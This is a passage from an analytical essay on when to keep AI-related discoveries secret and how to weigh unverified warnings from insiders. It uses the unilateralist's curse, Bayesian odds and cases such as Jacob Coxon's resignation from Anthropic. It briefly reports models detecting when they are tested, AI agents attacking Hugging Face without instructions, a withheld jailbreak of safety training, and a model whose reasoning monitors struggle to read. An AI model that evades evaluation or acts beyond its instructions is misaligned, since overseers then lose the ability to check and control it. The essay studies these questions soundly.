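In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) describes initially finding the case for secrecy persuasive, but no longer doing so after seeing it in practice. Beren's main objection is that nobody can criticise an idea they haven't heard. People who think they have found something too dangerous to discuss rarely search the literature properly, because they don't plan to pursue the idea. Even a good search may not reveal that several doctoral students have already tried the idea and abandoned it, since researchers seldom publish failures. Beren recalls many supposedly hazardous ideas that had already been public for years, with mixed results.

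Secrecy may also slow safety research more than the research it is meant to slow, which is work that improves AI's capabilities. Capabilities researchers are more numerous, publish freely and can test their ideas quickly. Restricting new findings to a few senior safety researchers makes it harder for newcomers to enter safety research and barely affects capabilities work. Managers can also abuse secrecy, for example by refusing to explain a decision or by threatening to fire a whistleblower for spreading hazardous information.

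This is one person's experience, and Beren could judge only the ideas that people eventually revealed. Someone with a truly dangerous idea may have kept it to themselves. Beren accepts that secrecy is sometimes right, but only with strong evidence that an idea meets four conditions:

- it improves capability more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference;
- it works on real systems at scale;
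- the field doesn't already know about it;
- it has no implications for safety.

Independent researchers will struggle to meet the second condition, because few can afford to train a large model. The example researcher could meet it easily, since her company is already training one. But her design fails the fourth condition because it has obvious implications for safety. Read strictly, the conditions would therefore let her publish it even if it made every competitor's models much more capable. Beren probably didn't intend this, as the same essay advises against sharing a technique that speeds up training a hundredfold.

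Silence also achieves less if someone else is about to make the same discovery. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody, but he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. In such a case, silence only delays the danger. The delay is useful if somebody prepares defences in the meantime, so the people who could do that need to know about the danger.

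### Independent researchers with a secret

Ahmed Amer, who describes himself as a professional tester of AI safety, claimed in a LessWrong post that he had found a way around the safety training of many leading models. He withheld the method as an information hazard. He admitted that this gave his post a "trust me" energy and that readers might rightly be sceptical. He had written to various security inboxes and offered to explain the method privately to other researchers.

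LessWrong's moderators rejected the post under rules against text that relies heavily on a language model and against basic case studies of conversations with one. They said they receive several such submissions a day, usually from people who are wrong about how new their findings are. They also said they hadn't necessarily examined this one in detail. Their decision is some evidence about the usual quality of such claims, but very little about whether Amer was right.

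Another forum user believed they had thought of an architecture that could produce artificial general intelligence within three to five years, and asked whether to keep it secret. Someone replied that a person who couldn't build it was unlikely to be right and could safely publish. Others warned that somebody else had probably thought of it already. One participant kept similar ideas private because they thought publishing would speed up dangerous work if the ideas were correct and do nothing if they were wrong. But publishing a wrong idea can be useful if it helps people find out that the idea is wrong.

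An outsider who finds a weakness in a public model can let an expert choose the test and see the result, and the company can check its own logs. Someone with only an untested architecture has no comparable evidence to offer.

### When any one person can publish

Suppose ten people know about a dangerous design, and each decides alone whether publishing it would do more good than harm. If publication would in fact be harmful, it takes only one of them to get this wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of n people independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

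1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten people each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. The most optimistic person in the group decides the outcome, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

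The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Colleagues who have all read the same misleading memo tend to make the same mistake. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of publication would stay at 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it, because they believed secrecy was shutting the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

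Under their "principle of conformity", people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could discuss the decision with each other, although discussing a hazardous secret might spread it. They could also require stronger evidence before acting as the group grows. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. In a group of four, each person should act only if the apparent net benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

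Each person could also ask how a majority of those able to publish would vote, and follow that result even if she disagrees. Scientists have sometimes made such decisions collectively. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until participants at a conference the following February agreed on safety guidelines.

#### Does the curse apply to whistleblowers?

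Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the failing American war in Vietnam. Most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among his peers would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to conformity and concede that universal conformity might not have improved history. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against the principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse doesn't apply in the same way to people who allow for their own fallibility.

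At an AI company, contracts, unsold shares and the fear of dismissal already discourage people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that more conformity does harm where a group is already too cautious. A vote among the example researcher's colleagues would also include the people who chose the design. The unilateralist's curse is a good reason not to post that design online, because she could never take it back, but a much weaker reason not to tell a regulator, who can investigate and drop the matter if she is wrong.

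The curse also applies when any one person can block something useful. Conjecture required every member of a private project to agree before it published anything about the project. If ten members each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a valuable safety result 65% of the time.

### Telling a trusted reader first

The researcher in the example could show her evidence in stages to one competent reviewer whom the law allows her to tell. The reviewer would see the test results first, and the design only if the results left an important question open. If the evidence was convincing, the reviewer could tell others that the danger was real without repeating the details. But this would persuade only people who trusted the reviewer's honesty and judgement.

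Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release and gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. Those organisations could test the model's abilities themselves, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic or on organisations it had selected.

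Each extra reader could also leak the secret. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everyone knows it. This is too pessimistic, since four governments kept the hydrogen bomb's mechanism secret for years. Beren worries instead that a small circle of trusted readers would have too many claims to assess and would lack outsiders' insights.

### Coordinated disclosure

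Computer security researchers used to disagree about whether to publish software flaws at all. Some feared that publication would give attackers instructions, while others thought it would let users protect themselves and push companies to fix their products. According to Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the debate settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Some research groups set strict deadlines so that the maker can't delay publication indefinitely.

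Anthropic follows this process for flaws that its models find in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, but it knew of fixes for only 629 of those findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them as real, but people still need time to check and repair so many flaws. When Anthropic first described what Mythos Preview could do, it could discuss only about 1% of the flaws the model had found, because the rest had not yet been fixed.

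Coordinated disclosure works if the recipient can fix the problem and wants to. A developer can try to fix a weakness in a released model with more training, though Amer doubted this would work for the weakness he claimed to have found. If the danger comes from an architecture the developer chose, there is no patch to wait for, and publishing the design after a deadline could give it to other companies.

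The example researcher could still borrow the idea of a deadline. She could tell her company in writing that she would go to a regulator if it hadn't addressed her concern by a certain date. This would give her managers a reason to respond, but also advance notice that she might report them.

### Proving a result without the method

In March 2026 Babbush and Neven's team at Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits previously thought necessary. The team didn't want to give attackers the circuit, the sequence of operations that would do this, but worried that an estimate without evidence could damage confidence in the currencies. It therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a reader verify a program's output without seeing the secret input.

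Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) illustrates zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers. A reader can verify that the total is 5 but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's proof, the secret input was the circuit, and the program tested it on 9,024 random inputs and counted the operations and qubits it needed.

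Trail of Bits, a security company, then used bugs in the checking program to produce a false proof that appeared to beat Google's result. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But a zero-knowledge proof shows only that the checking program accepted the secret input, so readers also need to trust the program.

The secret itself lasted about two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out circuits with similar costs by reading the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney had discovered the original improvement and never expected the secret to survive the year. He gives three reasons why this kind of secrecy tends to fail:

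- announcing a hidden solution attracts more people to the problem;
- knowing that a solution exists can make it easier to find;
- the announcement tells anyone willing to use force who has the secret.

Gidney now thinks his team should simply publish. His reasons would apply to someone who announced that she knew a secret way to make AI models more capable. The researcher in our example would attract fewer imitators if she described only the danger, not the gain in performance.

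She would also find it hard to construct a zero-knowledge proof, because a program can count qubits much more easily than it can judge whether a model's reasoning is readable. A supervised test would be more practical. The company would have to provide access, and an outside evaluator could then choose the tasks, run the model and record how often monitors missed a harmful action. The results would show how the model behaved on those tasks without revealing its design, but they wouldn't establish that the architecture caused that behavior.

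### Proving what someone knew, and when

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Anyone with the document can repeat the calculation and get the same string. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash. A researcher can therefore publish the hash of a warning and keep the warning private. If she releases the warning a year later, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

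Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes that record the software flaws its models find. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers details such as the affected project, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The public sees only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the project's maintainers. Anthropic then adds its severity ratings, and it names the project when the disclosure period ends. The ledger contained 7,349 entries on 2 November.

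A match proves that the document existed by the time its author published the hash, but not that its contents were true. Anthropic has withdrawn some of its findings. It also warns that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash, so a sceptical reader should rely on the first date recorded by someone independent.

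A dishonest person could publish hashes of a dozen contradictory predictions and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic never removes hashes from its ledger, so readers can see how many it has not explained. Readers can't do this check for a single hash on social media, because the same person may have posted others elsewhere. If a document is short, a colleague could also work out its contents by hashing likely sentences until one matched. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

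The example researcher could ask her lawyer to keep her written account and publish its hash without her name. If an accident happened later, she could release the account to prove that she had described the danger beforehand. Until then, the hash would give nobody a reason to believe her.

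## How much should an unverified warning change a listener's mind?

A listener who can't check a warning can still consider how likely someone would be to give it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The warning should change the listener's mind a good deal if people would seldom give it unless it were true, but almost not at all if they would give it about as readily if it were false, however alarming it sounds.

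### The arithmetic of a warning

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, puts numbers on this. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% means 5 chances for and 95 against, or odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

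Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is training a model whose reasoning nobody can read. An insider then tells him that it is. He thinks she would report this with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, since she might have misread a document. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 6:19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24%.

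The claim is still more likely to be false than true, even though the source is fairly reliable. If 50 of 1,000 similar claims were true, insiders would report 30 of the true ones and 95 of the 950 false ones. Only 30 of those 125 reports would be right.

If a second, equally reliable insider independently makes the same report, the official multiplies the odds by 6 again, to 36:19, or a probability of 65%. The reports are independent if the insiders have no shared reason to be wrong, such as having misread the same memo. Two engineers who ran separate tests might qualify.

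If the official instead reads the first insider's story in two newspapers that both spoke only to her, the probability stays at 24%. The second article adds nothing, because she would have told the second reporter the same thing whether or not it was true.

A second-hand claim, from someone who relies on another person's word, is weaker still. Suppose the official never meets the insider and hears the story from a mutual acquaintance. Three times in ten, this acquaintance would pass on such a story regardless of the truth, because he enjoys it. Otherwise he repeats faithfully whatever the insider said, and says nothing if she said nothing. The official's chance of hearing the story is then:

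- 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 if the claim is true;
- 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 if it is false.

The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to just under 2, and the official should put the claim at about 9%.

These results depend on guesses. Someone who started at 1% would reach only 6% after hearing from the first insider directly, so two sensible people can hear the same warning and still disagree. The guess about false reports matters most. If the insider would raise a false alarm with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, her report raises the official's estimate from 5% to less than 10%.

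A listener can easily underestimate the chance of hearing a warning when there is no danger, because warnings usually come from people who chose to speak. A company with thousands of staff probably employs somebody who is both mistaken and willing to talk, just as a large group that knows a secret probably includes somebody who misjudges whether to publish it. A warning is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from an engineer whom an official picked in advance to question than when a volunteer says the same thing.

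### Four questions about a source

Few people can estimate these probabilities directly. Four narrower questions help:

- Is the speaker sincere?
- Was the speaker placed to know?
- Is the speaker competent to judge?
- Has whoever passed the claim on reported it correctly?

A warning's strength in one respect can't make up for its weakness in another. An honest recruiter who has never seen a model's test results is still a poor source on them, and a listener can learn little from an excellent engineer's warning if a headline has changed its meaning.

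Listeners often give too much weight to sacrifice. When Kokotajlo put his OpenAI shares at risk, he gave strong evidence that he meant what he said, since few people would risk so much money to keep up a pretence. But people also give up money and careers for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. Suppose one in five of the insider's possible false reports would be a lie and the rest honest mistakes. If she resigns in protest and convinces the official that she isn't lying, the chance of a false report drops from 0.1 to 0.08, and the probability that her claim is true rises from 24% to 28%. Her resignation would matter much more if lying had been the main worry.

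### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's unreleased chatbot system LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. He had been talking to it for months to test whether it used discriminatory language. Google placed him on paid leave, then dismissed him that July. It called his claim wholly unfounded and said he had broken its confidentiality rules.

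Lemoine appears to have been sincere, and he lost his job over his belief. He was also better placed to judge the system than almost any outsider, because he had spent a long time with it and the public couldn't use it. Readers didn't have to rely on his summary of the conversations because he published a transcript, although he had edited it and combined several sessions.

The weak point in Lemoine's warning was his ability, or anyone's, to judge sentience from a conversation. LaMDA had learned to continue human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings. Such a system would probably talk about its feelings when prompted, whether or not it had any, and Lemoine's questions prompted it to. The transcript's likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and reading more conversations like it would not have helped much.

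This does not prove that LaMDA had no feelings, and neither does Google's denial, since the company had an obvious interest in denying it. Lemoine would have been a much stronger witness to something he could observe, such as a manager deleting a test result.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge amount of data. He accused them of "gambling with our lives" and racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

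In his most famous sentence, he claimed that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. He was describing other people's beliefs, but some headlines presented the statement as his own prediction, including *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* also reported that he was leaving Anthropic after three years. He had been there for four months, so the article made him seem a better witness to the company than he was.

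#### What he observed

Coxon's evidence was mostly general. When the presenter of NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026) asked what he had seen, he said it was mainly how fast AI systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them safely. When the presenter asked for something that was already happening, he described the attack on Hugging Face, which was public knowledge and took place after he had left OpenAI.

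Coxon did report some things from his own work. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that models now detect when people are testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact" of working with them. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually make it do so. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) adds that he told WIRED he considered Anthropic by far the more responsible of his two employers.

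These remarks are consistent with his charge that neither company was acting responsibly if he considers the race itself irresponsible, however careful one company is. The Wall Street Journal interviewed him before he posted. According to its account, quoted in Queally's *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*, Coxon thought Anthropic's safety efforts were earnest but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

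#### What colleagues said in private

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press, but said, "I hear the same people express fear privately". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", and insisted that he was quoting them word for word.

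Coxon witnessed those conversations first-hand, although he named nobody who took part. But he can give only a second-hand account of what frightened his colleagues. They may have seen something alarming in an unreleased model, or they may have been worried by arguments that anyone can read. A listener who infers from their fear that they have seen something is going beyond what Coxon said. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

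#### Hubinger's confirmation

Within a day, Evan Hubinger publicly confirmed part of this. He leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

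Two colleagues supported Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, said that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

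Hubinger knows his own beliefs better than anyone else, and he has no obvious reason to invent a fear that embarrasses his employer. His reply should therefore leave little doubt that some senior people at Anthropic think AI might kill everyone. It can't show that most people in the industry agree. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) found that many researchers share some version of Coxon's concern but that others don't.

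The reply is much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone. People who consider that a serious possibility are more likely to choose a career in alignment, so the head of an alignment team might well give a figure above 10% even if the true risk were tiny. He and Coxon also worked at the same company and probably knew many of the same people and arguments, so their views probably rest more on shared information than on separate investigation.

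Hubinger then qualified his warning, writing "I think the risk from present models is low" in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying there was no risk of extinction "right now". Someone who saw only the first posts could easily have concluded that current chatbots might kill them.

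#### Facts and forecasts

Coxon's warning contained both claims about the present and forecasts. Someone with enough access could disprove a false claim about the present now, but no one can check a forecast until its date arrives.

| What Coxon said | Kind of claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Fact about beliefs | Hubinger and Marks confirmed it for themselves and colleagues; others in the field disagree |
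| Senior people are more afraid than they admit to the press | Fact about beliefs | Coxon heard them but named nobody; Marks's remark about senior staff partly fits |
| OpenAI's agents attacked another company without instructions to do so | Fact about an event | OpenAI and outside investigators documented the attack |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | Depends on whether the race itself counts as irresponsible |
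| Superhuman systems will arrive soon, and people may lose control of them | Forecast | Arguments and trends; nobody can observe it yet |

Hubinger's 10% also belongs among the forecasts. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that it was a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast. It is also almost impossible to score. Humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't prove Hubinger wrong, because his figure left a chance of almost 90% for that outcome. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every day for a year builds up a record that anyone can check, but nobody can do that for extinction.

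Estimates of this kind can also depend on the wording of the question. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers typically gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question specified that the disaster resulted from people losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first. The survey is therefore poor evidence for any exact number, though it is reasonable evidence that researchers took the risk seriously.

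#### The sceptics

Several journalists objected that Coxon had offered no proof. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of managers ignoring a warning, and noted that Coxon had not named a project that anyone could stop. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and feared that general alarm would produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had disclosed nothing private about its practices.

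They are right that he gave a regulator very little to investigate. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, but the word fits only loosely, since he had inside knowledge and described a danger but reported no particular project or act. Confidentiality agreements can't fully explain his vagueness, because he didn't claim to be withholding a secret. But the objection applies to accusations, and he was mostly asking researchers to reconsider their work. The arguments about where AI is heading don't depend on leaked documents. Forlini herself thought his lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

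Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, accepted that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of researchers at the leading companies share Coxon's views, but he questioned their judgement. He thinks people at those companies, especially Anthropic, work with a religious energy that distorts how they see technical progress. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

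In his main argument, about recursive self-improvement, Lambert expects AI to speed up AI research, but by much less than many insiders predict, because models remain weak at intuition and creativity, and people still have to build models and allocate resources. He concedes that many of these insiders have repeatedly forecast AI's abilities better than he did. Their record should count for something, though it doesn't guarantee that their next forecast is right. It supports their claims about how capable models will become more than their claims about extinction, a subject on which they have no record. One reader replied to Lambert that the Hugging Face attack had already shown a serious loss of control without recursive self-improvement.

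The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, in which developers give a model hacking tools, remove its safeguards and let it run for days without supervision. He thinks companies could stop building such systems and lose almost no revenue. He suggests that Hubinger probably had these agents in mind, but Hubinger had said he was worried about superintelligence. Neither man thinks present systems could wipe out humanity, so they disagree less about those systems than Newport's title implies.

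None of these critics showed that Coxon had misreported his colleagues' beliefs, and Lambert largely agreed with his account of them. The critics disagree with his forecast, so a listener could accept nearly everything Coxon reported as fact and still consider that forecast far too gloomy.

#### Reach is not evidence

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with Jan Leike's very similar post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024, which had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on resigning from Anthropic in February 2026, which had about 1 million. Coxon's post spread further because the public had turned against data centres and the Hugging Face attack had made the danger easier to imagine, not because the argument had become a hundred times stronger since February.

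Lichtenberg draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience counts neither for nor against him. Lambert suspects that Coxon arranged support from advocacy groups in advance, but that doesn't count either way, because people who believe they have an urgent message also plan how to spread it.

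Two more researchers, who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spoke out two days later, according to Mint. Their warnings should count for more if each had evidence that Coxon lacked. If they were relying on the same public incidents, they were adding their judgement of those incidents but no new facts.

### Marketing, grudges and silence

Warnings that AI might end the world can help to sell it, because they imply that it is very powerful. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating risks to boost the company's reputation and business. Amodei replied that some of his claims could already be verified and that others would depend on the future.

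Bayes' rule shows how much this objection should count. If a company would issue a warning with probability 0.6 when the danger was real and 0.5 when it wasn't, the warning would raise a listener's estimate that the danger is real only from 5% to about 6%. The objection therefore removes most of the weight of the company's word, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it was before the warning. It also has no bearing on evidence that outsiders can examine, such as a published test.

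The suggestion that Coxon was taking part in a marketing stunt fits the evidence badly. His denial is weak evidence, because a marketer would deny it too. His financial interests are better evidence. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a rise in the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. He has gained fame and probably better job prospects, although he could hardly have counted on 100 million views.

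Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so the objection applies more strongly to him. A frank safety researcher may help the image of a company that markets itself as careful. But it is odd to tell customers and investors that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence while it prepares to list its shares. Newport responded by suggesting a consumer boycott and action by Congress.

Critics also call some whistleblowers disgruntled. A grudge does make a false or slanted report more likely. But a person may hold a grudge because the company ignored or punished her warning, in which case what she is reporting partly caused her anger. It helps to find out whether she raised the concern before the quarrel and how much of her account rests on documents. Coxon left by choice and praised his former colleagues' intentions, which is unusual for someone with a grudge.

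The people who stay have biases too. They have salaries, unvested shares and friends at the company, and anyone who concluded the work was indefensible would have to explain why she was still doing it. Their silence often reassures listeners, but whether it should depends on how freely employees can speak.

In the invented example, the insider would report the dangerous model with probability 0.6 if it existed and 0.1 if it didn't. If the official asked her and she said nothing, his estimate should fall from 5% to about 2%. Now suppose that fear of dismissal makes her ten times less likely to speak in either case, so the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.01. Her silence would then be almost uninformative, lowering his estimate only to 4.8%. But a warning from her would be as credible as before, because the likelihood ratio would still be 6.

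People who leave are not a fair sample either, because the most worried employees have the most reason to leave. The senior staff Marks mentioned may worry more because they see more, or because the founders and early employees of a safety-minded company were already worried when they joined.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, has gathered recorded testimonies. Recordings let listeners hear a speaker's own words instead of relying on the kind of headline that distorted Coxon's claim, and notice where the speaker moves from describing an event to predicting one. But selection matters here too, because an organisation that collects testimonies about a danger will mostly hear from people who believe in it. The number of recordings therefore shows little about how common the worry is. The most useful recordings are those in which the speaker saw something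 that the others didn't.

### Q* and Astra again

The four questions have different answers for different parts of the Q* story. Outsiders can't judge whether Reuters' anonymous sources were sincere, in a position to know or competent, and some outlets did not repeat the story correctly. Readers in November 2023 still had fair grounds to believe the project existed, because The Information had reported on it separately. They had much less reason to change their minds about whether it could threaten humanity, because that claim was a forecast by people whose letter no outsider had seen.

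OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor had a high likelihood ratio, because a company would seldom announce this if it were false. Pachocki's assurance about the model's depth should count for less, since OpenAI had reason to offer it whether or not it was true, but it still counts for something because many of his colleagues could have exposed a false figure. The widespread alarm on the first evening added almost nothing to the probability that the report was true, since nearly everyone was reacting to one anonymous source. Experts such as Greenblatt were useful for working out what the design would mean if the source was right.

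### Acting on a weak warning

A listener doesn't have to believe a warning before acting on it. Suppose the model in the invented example, if dangerous, would cause a $100 million accident. The official could order a check that costs $1 million, or pause the training at a cost of $50 million, and either would prevent the accident. The check is worth its cost if the probability of danger is above 1%, and the pause if it is above 50%.

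The second-hand story, at 9%, and the insider's direct report, at 24%, would therefore each justify the check but not the pause. Two independent insiders, at 65%, would justify pausing if no check was possible. If a reliable check was available, the official should still order that first, because it costs much less.

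## Who could check a claim about a secret system?

The European Commission is probably the outside body best placed to check a claim about a secret AI system. It can receive anonymous reports from insiders, demand a company's documents and test its models. But these powers are clearest for models already on the European market. Most other outside checks depend on the developer's cooperation, and even a subpoena doesn't always produce useful records.

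### How an investigation could work

Suppose the example researcher takes her concern to an official she can legally tell. The official has to turn "this design is dangerous" into questions that can be answered, then answer them without exposing her.

The official who receives a whistleblower's report should first store it securely, acknowledge it and agree with her on a safe way to ask questions. Ganz and Koch want independent fact finders to oversee investigations of such reports, with clear deadlines and chances for the whistleblower to contribute.

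The official next has to confirm who she is. Asking the company would give her away, so the official needs other evidence, such as her employment contract. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest looking at a person's publications and social media, and testing whether they know what someone in that job should know. Even a genuine employee may never have worked on the model in question, so the official should also ask how she learned each fact, such as by seeing it herself or hearing it from a colleague.

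The official can then ask for details that somebody could check. If the whistleblower reports that monitors catch fewer harmful actions than they did with the previous model, the official needs to know who ran the tests, when, and where the company keeps the results. Asking her what would show that she was wrong also helps, because she might realise, for example, that the two tests used different monitors.

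Other witnesses are most useful if the official chooses them, because colleagues the whistleblower suggests may have relied on the same memo she did. The official should interview them separately and start with open questions that don't reveal her account. There may be many people to ask. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4 in OpenAI's list, though far fewer may know about a sensitive design decision.

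Records from before the dispute are better still, especially test logs, training settings and the messages in which managers approved the design. An evaluator could also repeat the tests, but would need to know that the company had supplied the right version of the model. Ordinary access to a model's answers would not settle a claim about its architecture, so the official would need design documents, which are among a company's most closely guarded records.

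If the evidence is still inconclusive at the end, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking the company to clarify, then investigating the particular staff, site or activity in doubt more closely. The official should also tell the researcher what the investigation covered and whether more information would help. According to Ganz and Koch, the belief that nobody will act is what most deters potential whistleblowers.

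| Step | What the company can withhold | What a mistaken or false report could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Little, though its NDA may require her to disclose the contact | Staff time, and delays to other reports |
| Confirm her position | Lists of who works on the project | An impostor could use the official to extract a competitor's secrets |
| Ask for checkable facts | Information from other teams, which she may never have seen | Some of an expert's time |
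| Seek other witnesses | Names of staff, and private access to them | Suspicion of innocent colleagues, and rumours about the company |
| Obtain records or test the model | Trade secrets, legal advice and the disputed version of the model | Engineers' time, delays and a greater risk of theft |
| Tell her the outcome | Consent to share confidential findings | Lasting damage to the company's reputation if the allegation leaks but its refutation doesn't |

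The early steps take little effort and should reveal many honest mistakes. Investigators can save the more demanding requests for reports that survive those steps. But if the company might delete evidence, an official with the power to order its preservation should do so early on.

### What 30 well-known whistleblowers can teach an AI office

An office that investigates reports about AI must first persuade people to send them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) examines what encouraged and deterred whistleblowers in other industries. Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia, excluding any from before 1970, and typically spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each one. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

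Some facts were missing, so many of the results are ranges. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the upper figure also includes every case where the answer is unknown.

- **Motive:** at least 26 of the 30 (87%) appeared to act partly for moral reasons. At least ten also had a grudge, and eight had a financial motive.
- **Retaliation:** 57% to 67% suffered some form of it. Between 20% and 30% were unjustly dismissed, and at least four people received death threats.
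- **Reward:** only four used a formal process that could have paid them.
- **Anonymity:** four sought it, and all four obtained it at first, but two of them were later identified.
- **Route:** half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it.

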